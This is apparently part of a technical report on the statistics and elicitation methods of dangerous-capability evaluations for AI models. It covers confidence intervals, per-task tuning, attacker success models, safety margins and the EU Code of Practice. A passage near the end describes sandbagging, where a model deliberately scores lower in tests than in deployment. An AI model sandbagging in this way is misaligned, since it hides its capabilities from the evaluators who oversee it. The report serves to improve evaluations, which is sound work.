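
The task × setting spread gives a rough estimate of the benefit of perfect per-task tuning. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With five settings and a spread of 0.5, the best setting for a typical task therefore adds about 0.58 to the log-odds, which raises a success rate from 0.30 to 0.43.

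| Task × setting spread (log-odds) | Best of five, from 0.05 | Best of five, from 0.30 | Best of five, from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

A real search would gain less because it sometimes picks the wrong setting. With a spread of 0.5, fresh attempts under the chosen setting would succeed at a rate of about 0.38 after ten search attempts per setting, and about 0.41 after 40. The possible real gain of 13 points is smaller than the 17 points that luck alone added in the earlier example with five equal settings.

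An evaluator can estimate the spread without finding the best setting for each task. Suppose the evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 79 tasks under each of five settings, as in the 2025 joint test's temperature runs, and the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others for about half the tasks. If the true spread is 0.5, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.6. That interval would be narrow enough to decide whether per-task tuning is worthwhile.

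Existing studies suggest that changing a setting affects some tasks differently from others, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted statistical models with task × scaffold and model × scaffold terms to 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. They found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves even when its overall score doesn't improve. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that interactions between reasoning strategies and individual questions were among the largest sources of variation in its results. Some of that variation may be chance, which is hard to separate from such interactions when there are few runs. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a similar decomposition for the effects of prompts and describes its estimate as an upper bound.

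Hardy and colleagues also measured how reliably benchmarks rank models, on a scale from 0 (the ranking reflects only noise) to 1 (it reflects only lasting differences). Rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves, meant to hold for other scaffolds too, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would raise these scores by at most 0.10, because more tasks don't average out the model × scaffold effects. A ranking from one fixed scaffold can therefore be very precise and still not hold under another. Most of the benchmarks they list in detail had only two or three scaffolds, so the size of this effect on any single benchmark is uncertain.

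*Agent psychometrics* (2026) seems to show smaller interactions. It represents an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. The model parts, estimated from the full data, correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated under a single scaffold. But the full data included that scaffold's results, and each model had results from only about two other scaffolds on average, so a high correlation was likely anyway.

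All these estimates depend on which settings the evaluator includes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, answer format and level of reasoning the same. A prompt that hints at the solution would fail this condition and inflate the measured spread.

### Choosing a method for a small evaluation

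Ordinary standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many results are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them in simulations with known success rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on these standard errors contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Clustered standard errors also failed with few questions. Bayesian intervals did well, as did the Wilson interval, a standard formula for success rates. The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main simulations because the true rates were drawn from the same distribution it used as its prior, although Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions.

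*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compared a hierarchical Bayesian model with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. The hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times as stable as the cluster bootstrap's when the amount of data changed. This stability is useful when attempts are expensive, but stable estimates can still be wrong, since a strong prior can pull them towards the same value whatever the results are. A simulation with a known effect would be a better test of accuracy.

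NIST applied a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, to 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. The method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but had narrower intervals. It also separated variation between questions from variation across repeated attempts at the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% both on questions about tables of data and on questions about logical fallacies, but they were more consistent on individual questions about tables. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how success rates vary, some of which the evaluator can check. These assumptions need particular care for agents, whose success rates often cluster near 0 and 1.

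For a simple comparison of two models on 79 tasks, the paired interval is usually good enough and needs fewer assumptions than a hierarchical model. A hierarchical model is more useful for estimating interactions or combining many small groups of results. Luettgau and colleagues argue that it also removes the need to correct for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the effects together. Their argument is reasonable when partial pooling shrinks chance differences, but not when wide, separate priors leave those differences almost unchanged.

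### A Bayesian alternative to pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. With the default prior, a task with c successes in n attempts has an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(n + 2). If every task has the same number of attempts, averaging these estimates ranks models in the same order as their ordinary average scores. A simple formula gives the uncertainty in the average.

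They found that this ranking settled after fewer attempts than rankings by pass@k. On one mathematics competition, it took about 44 attempts per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. But they defined the correct ranking as the one by average score after 80 attempts, which favours their method. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can rank models differently even with unlimited data. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.45 on each of two tasks has a lower average score than a model that always solves one and never solves the other, but the first model's pass@5 is 0.95 and the second's is 0.50. An evaluator who wants to know whether five attempts would be enough still needs pass@k.

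The default prior can also mislead when success is rare. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 79 tasks, the method estimates its average success rate at 8.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6.6% to 10.0%, because it starts by assuming, separately for each task, that every success rate is equally plausible. The ranking is unaffected, but a model could appear to exceed a 5% threshold without a single success. A hierarchical prior avoids this because failures on some tasks lower the estimates for the others.

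Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is stricter than necessary when the models attempt the same tasks. In the earlier comparison of A and B, the separate intervals would overlap unless the lead was above 0.176, whereas the paired analysis detects a lead of 0.077. Luettgau and colleagues use a similar rule, and also treat two models as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. This is risky because a model with very few results has a wide interval that can easily contain the other.

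### Showing that a model is below a threshold

To show that a capability is below a threshold, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a task under one setting. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly 0. Instead, the evaluator can find the highest success rate at which 50 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

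(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 0.058

This is a one-sided 95% limit. Exact two-sided 95% intervals, which many programs calculate by default, have an upper end of 0.071.

The limit applies to one task under one setting. If the 50 failures came from ten attempts at each of five tasks, they would provide much weaker evidence about similar tasks. A model that could reliably solve 45% of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of being tested on five it couldn't solve.

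Spreading the attempts over several settings also weakens the limit. Suppose the model fails ten times under each of five settings. For all five limits to hold together with 95% confidence, the evaluator can allow each a 1% chance of error. The limit on the success rate under each setting is then 1 − 0.01^(1/10) = 0.369, which also applies to the best of the five.

If the evaluator needs only one limit for the best setting, this is more cautious than necessary. The limit can fail only if the truly best setting had unusually unlucky results, and the chance of that is 5% however many other settings the evaluator tried. The ordinary calculation for ten failures then gives 0.259, still more than four times the limit of 0.058 from 50 attempts under one setting. Lowering the limit for the best of five settings to 0.058 would take 50 failures under each, or 250 attempts in total.

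A hierarchical model could give a lower limit by assuming that the settings have similar success rates. But when every attempt fails, the results contain almost no information about how much the settings differ, so the prior largely determines the limit.

When a threshold applies to a whole suite, evaluators need a confidence interval for the combined score. In its 2024 protocol, METR averages the runs of each task, averages the tasks within each difficulty level, and then adds up the level averages. Each level covers tasks that take people four times as long as those in the level below, so a total of L corresponds to a time horizon of 4^L/60 hours. METR considered models with a horizon below 1 hour unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. Suppose a model scores L = 2.5, a horizon of about half an hour, with a standard error of 0.3. The upper end of its 95% interval is 3.09, or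 about 1.2 hours, so the evaluator can't yet conclude that the model is below the threshold.

### Correcting for early stopping

If the interval includes the threshold, METR has the evaluator either treat the model as above the threshold or rerun all the tasks until the interval is below it, correcting for early stopping. The correction is needed because each new round is another chance to get a favourable result by luck. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, a 95% interval will lie entirely below it about 2.5% of the time. Without a correction, an evaluator who checks after each of five equal rounds and stops as soon as the interval is below the threshold will wrongly clear the model about 7% of the time.

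The simplest correction is to set a maximum number of rounds in advance and divide the permitted error equally among them. With five rounds and a total error of 5%, each round would use a 99% one-sided limit. After five rounds of ten attempts, all failing, the upper limit for one task under one setting would be 0.088, compared with 0.058 without the correction. Other plans keep most of the permitted error for the last round, which makes early clearance harder but reduces precision only slightly if the evaluation runs to the end.

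Stopping when the interval reaches a chosen width, as Hariri and colleagues suggest, creates much less bias, because the decision depends mainly on precision and not on whether the model passed. Bayesian estimates don't remove the problem of stopping at a favourable result. The posterior distribution may still correctly describe what the prior and the data imply, but repeated checks make the evaluator more likely to wrongly clear a model at the threshold.

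Reruns also can't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is about 3.2 points in Miller's example with 79 tasks. If the score stayed at 0.55 and the threshold for the wider population of tasks was 0.60, the upper end of the interval would remain at about 0.61 after any number of reruns, and only new tasks could bring it below the threshold.

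## Comparing models versus bounding what an attacker could achieve

An evaluator has good reason to run two models in the same way when comparing their capabilities. But to find out whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network, the evaluator has to measure what that person could get from it with whatever prompts and software they would use. A setting that suits one aim may be wrong for the other.

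### The case for a fixed setting

The main reason to fix the setting is to make models comparable. If an evaluator spends a week on model A's prompt and ten minutes on model B's, A may score higher because of the extra work. A fixed setting rules this out. It is also easier to reproduce, since another team can copy one configuration instead of repeating a search.

A fixed setting also gives the evaluator less discretion. A developer that hopes for a low score on a dangerous-capability test could put little effort into tuning and still report truthfully that it had tuned. It can't do this if someone else chose the setting in advance.

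Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) fixed the temperature in *GPTNT* to keep results comparable. The benchmark uses a cooperative video game to test collaboration, not dangerous capabilities. One model sees a bomb but has no instructions for defusing it, and another has the instructions but can't see the bomb, so they have to exchange messages before time runs out.

Parekh and colleagues ran all five models at a temperature of 0.6. They did not tune it for each model because the scores would then mix the effect of the sampling parameters with the capabilities they wanted to measure. They chose a minimal scaffold because a richer one would add abilities of its own, and a plain text format for actions because a standard tool-calling format would favour models whose developers had trained them on it.

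### How a shared setting can favour one model

A shared temperature doesn't separate the two effects either. Each score still depends on how well the model works at 0.6, and a model that works best at 1.0 may lose more performance than a model that works best at 0.6.

Parekh and colleagues found in preliminary runs that models got stuck repeating themselves at temperatures of 0.3 or below. They then considered values from 0.4 to 0.8 and chose 0.6, partly because it matched advice on preventing repetition in InternVL 3.5, the weakest model they tested. But that advice seems to be for the model's extended reasoning, which they had switched off.

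Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models, which is outside the range they considered, so Gemini 3 Flash may have been at a disadvantage. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested two Gemini 3 models on physics questions, and the gap between them shrank but didn't disappear when the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.0. This is weak evidence because Google withdrew one of the models between the two comparisons, and the second used its successor.

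The choice of temperature probably didn't affect the main finding in GPTNT, which is that no model defused any of the ten main bombs in real time. The best model solved only 5 of the bombs' 34 puzzles. Temperature could easily affect the ranking, though, because some scores were nearly tied. On bombs with a single puzzle, with the clock stopped while the models worked, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defused 43 of 110 and GPT-5.2 defused 42. Parekh and colleagues write that they used the models to study the benchmark and not to compare them. A shared temperature is adequate for that purpose.

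A shared setting may also affect models differently. Parekh and colleagues left top-p and top-k at each provider's defaults, which can hide the effect of temperature. Some models also ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's documentation confirming this for the company's reasoning model.

Evaluators can reduce these problems without giving up comparability. They can run every model under several fixed settings and publish all the scores, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses. Or they can tune each model separately but use the same candidate settings, development tasks and number of attempts for all of them. Settings such as temperature can then differ between models, but the evaluator puts the same effort into tuning each one. The candidate settings can still favour a model, for example if the evaluator wrote all the prompts while working with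 an earlier model from the same developer.

### The case for tuning

People who get poor results from a model rewrite the prompt, switch to other software or raise the reasoning effort, and an attacker has a strong reason to do the same. A fixed setting measures performance without these adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers elicitation important even when the goal is only to measure typical performance, because the result should reflect how the model would perform in practice.

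Some adaptations take no skill. OpenAI's products already keep a model's reasoning from one step to the next, so GPT-6 Astra's score with ARC Prize's Standard harness understates the performance an ordinary user gets.

The consequences of an error also differ between the two aims. A score that is too low misranks a model in a comparison, but in a dangerous-capability test it can lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. Scores that are too high delay useful models and make later warnings less credible.

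Tuning also needs a limit, because if an expert keeps rewriting a prompt, the score ends up reflecting the expert's skill rather than the model's. The right limit depends on the skill, time and money of the attacker the evaluator has in mind.

Tuning is not always necessary. If a model clearly scores above a threshold under a fixed setting that an attacker could use, tuning can't change the finding that it exceeds the threshold. An evaluator can therefore start with the fixed setting and tune only for models that score below the threshold. This saves work, but the scores can't be used to rank the models, because the settings were tuned for only some of them.

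### What an attacker can learn from a failed attempt

Per-task tuning requires knowing which setting worked best on each task. An evaluator knows this because a grader marks every attempt, but an attacker may have no equivalent grader.

In the earlier example, five settings have success rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35 on the same task. An attacker's chances depend heavily on what they know.

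| What the attacker can do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Make one attempt, without knowing which setting is best | 0.20 |
| Make one attempt, knowing which setting is best | 0.35 |
| Try each setting once and recognise a success | 0.69 |
| Try each setting once, but pick one of the five results blindly | 0.20 |

The tuned success rate of 0.35 is correct only for an attacker who already knows the best setting. It is too low for an attacker who can recognise a success and try again, and too high for one who neither knows the best setting nor can recognise a success, even with extra attempts.

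Most attackers can check results to some extent. Suppose an attacker makes up to five attempts, each with a success rate of 0.20, and acts on the first result that passes a check. If the check accepts 90% of working results and 20% of failed ones, the attacker succeeds 46% of the time, compared with 67% if the check were perfect. If the check accepts 50% of failed results instead of 20%, the figure falls to 31%.

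Failure can also be costly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the attack with probability q, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)q]

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Success rate 0.20 (untuned) | Success rate 0.35 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.35 |

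When failed attempts have almost no consequences for the attacker, tuning adds only 2 points, because the attacker succeeds anyway. Tuning matters much more when failures are likely to end the attack, but then the attacker also has fewer chances to find the best setting.

Cyber tasks often give clear and quick feedback. An exploit either gives the attacker access or it doesn't, and an attacker can rehearse on their own copy of the software without alerting anyone. Such an attacker hardly needs to tune the temperature. Orly and colleagues found that spreading attempts evenly over a range of temperatures did only somewhat worse than using a single well-chosen temperature. Feedback is worse when the attacker can't rehearse, for example because they don't know what software the target runs.

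A laboratory procedure may take weeks to produce a result, and a failure doesn't show whether the instructions, the materials or the person's technique was at fault. If each trial took three weeks, running ten trials for each of five settings, one at a time, would take almost three years. Expert graders could compare the same settings by reading the model's written answers, so an evaluator who tunes for each question has feedback that a novice would lack.

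Tuning is still relevant to laboratory tasks. An attacker could choose a prompt using questions with known answers and then use it for the procedure, or could copy a published prompt. Someone with scientific training could also reject bad advice without trying it. Choosing the setting on separate development tasks, as in per-model tuning, imitates these attackers better than choosing it from the marked answers to each test question.

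### When a test can bound the risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on how much harm a model could do in a particular deployment. The evaluator defines a measure of the risk, builds tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, elicits the model's best performance on them, and extrapolates from the results to the real risk.

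In the elicitation step, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The resulting limit on what those people could achieve holds only if the team is at least as capable as they are. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and individually more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to attempt misuse. The argument depends on comparing labour and skill, which is easier than proving that no better prompt exists.

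That comparison should also include time. If 100 contractors each spend a week with the model, they put in 100 person-weeks of work, while ten attackers who spend six months put in about 260.

The argument also assumes that the model and everything around it stay the same. People keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods, so a limit that was correct at release can later be too low. For example, an upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard would have been far too low if it had been based on the older scaffold.

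Redwood Research suggests that developers forecast such improvements and rerun the evaluation as methods advance. At each rerun, the red team can use the same published methods as an attacker, so it doesn't have to predict them. This works while the model stays on the developer's secure servers, because the developer can add safeguards or restrict access if the result gets worse. Once the weights are published, the developer can still discover that the old limit was wrong, but it can't take the model back. The red team would have had to anticipate the work of the whole research community before release, which Redwood Research considers probably impossible.

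A model may also deliberately perform worse in the test than in deployment, which researchers call sandbagging, and it might do so under every prompt and temperature. Redwood Research discusses training the model on the dangerous tasks to remove this behaviour, but this can fail too. If an evaluator trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, the model might be sandbagging on only one of the other five, and the training might not change that. Tuning the setting gives even less protection, since it doesn't change the model.

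### Adding a safety margin or tuning further

An evaluator can allow for imperfect elicitation by adding a safety margin to the score before comparing it with the threshold. A confidence limit accounts only for random variation under the setting tested, so it can't replace this margin.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and a new model scores 0.48 under a fixed setting. On four earlier models, tuning raised scores by 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.14. Adding the largest gain gives 0.62, so the evaluator treats the new model as above the threshold. This method requires no extra runs and applies the same rule to every model.

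Suppose the evaluator tunes the new model and gets 0.52 on fresh attempts. A margin is still necessary, because the search may have missed better settings and scaffolds will improve, but it can be smaller. If the tuned scores of earlier models later rose by at most 5 points, adding that margin gives 0.57, which is still below the threshold. Further tuning is worthwhile here because it can change the decision, whereas it would be a waste of time for a model that scored 0.20 or 0.75.

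The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR's 2024 study of better scaffolds for GPT-4 was consistent with a gain of anything from nothing to 16 points, and a new model may respond differently from older ones. The margin also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. An increase from 0.48 to 0.62 is 14 points, or 0.57 in log-odds. For a model starting at 0.02, adding 14 points gives 0.16, while adding 0.57 in log-odds gives only 0.035. The log-odds scale seems more reasonable for gradual improvements, but it would badly underestimate the gain if a single fault in the scaffold were blocking nearly every attempt.

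No sensible margin can make up for a fault like that. A margin wide enough to cover the 36-point gain on CORE-Bench would put every model that scores above 0.24 over a threshold of 0.60. Evaluators have to find and fix such faults, and can then use a margin to cover smaller gains they missed.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Developers who sign it must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. The chapter's examples include training the model further and changing the computation, scaffolds, tools or prompts.

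The Code requires signatories to at least match both the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors and the scaffolds and tools that people can be expected to use with the model. A single default setting would rarely satisfy this, so the Code in effect requires some tuning. It doesn't specify whether developers should tune for each model or each task, and it doesn't require the same setting for different models.

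It also does not specify what resources a misuse actor has. For security, by contrast, it describes one class of threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar description of misuse actors would make it much easier to judge whether an evaluator had tuned enough.

The Code also requires reproducible results, meaning that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Developers can still tune settings as long as they record the final one. One way to demonstrate reproducibility is to give the AI Office the elicitation techniques along with the code and data.

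Comparability matters in the part of the Code that lets a developer avoid some requirements by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. If the developer tuned the elicitation settings carefully for the reference model and badly for the new one, the new model could pass this test when it shouldn't. Signatories have to allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code gives no figure.

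Evaluation teams must also have the resources to fix bugs and refusals that make scores too low. The same passage doesn't mention errors that make scores too high, although the general requirement for accurate results covers both kinds of error. METR (2025) wrote companies a template safety framework that follows the Code and includes state-of-the-art elicitation, reproducibility and safety margins.

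### What developers report doing

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's elicitation requirements with what eight developers reported about particular models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described adapting elicitation settings to the test.

| Developer and model | Attempts and computation | Scaffolds and tools | Prompts |
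|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a virology test | Context resets and automatic summaries in a cyber test, plus a code editor and a terminal | Revised after analysing failures in chemical, biological and nuclear tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at capture-the-flag tasks | Tools in cyber tests, scaffolds "where relevant" | Adapted "where relevant" |
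| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests | Scaffolds in cyber and machine-learning tests, tools in cyber tests | Adapted in cyber and in chemical, biological and nuclear tests |

For the other five developers (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba), the Institute found no mention of such methods.

Twelve attempts at a capture-the-flag task fairly imitate an attacker, because finding the hidden string confirms success. Five attempts at a virology question give a more cautious estimate, which may overstate what a novice could achieve, because the novice may not recognise the right answer among them.

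These reports describe past evaluations and don't commit the companies to using the same methods again. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is rewriting, treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound, but that isn't a requirement to tune for each task.

### What an evaluator can do in a week

Outside evaluators often have too little time for a thorough search. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks with a new model. AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

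Suppose an evaluator can run 200 attempts a day on a suite of 79 tasks and wants ten attempts per task in the final score.

| Policy | Attempts | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed setting | 790 | 4 |
| Per-model tuning: five settings on 20 development tasks, then 59 test tasks | 1,590 | 8 |
| Per-task tuning: five settings on every task, then fresh attempts | 4,740 | 24 |

Only the fixed setting fits into a five-day week. Per-model tuning fits into 20 business days, but per-task tuning doesn't. These figures leave out the time for setting up the tests and reading the transcripts.

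A smaller search can rule out a very bad temperature. Trying three settings five times each on the 20 development tasks takes 300 attempts, which brings the total for per-model tuning to 890, or about four and a half days. The evaluator could also run the suite under a fixed setting and then tune only the two or three tasks that matter most for the threshold, which adds less than a day at 60 attempts per task.

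More time would also let evaluators fix bugs, rerun tests and design new ones. Charnock and colleagues argue that this would reduce missed capabilities and false alarms. Longer evaluations would take up developers' staff time and might delay releases. Evaluators can prepare some scaffolds and prompts in advance on an older model, but the new model may need different ones. If they have time to test only one setting, a low score should have a wider safety margin than it would after a proper search.
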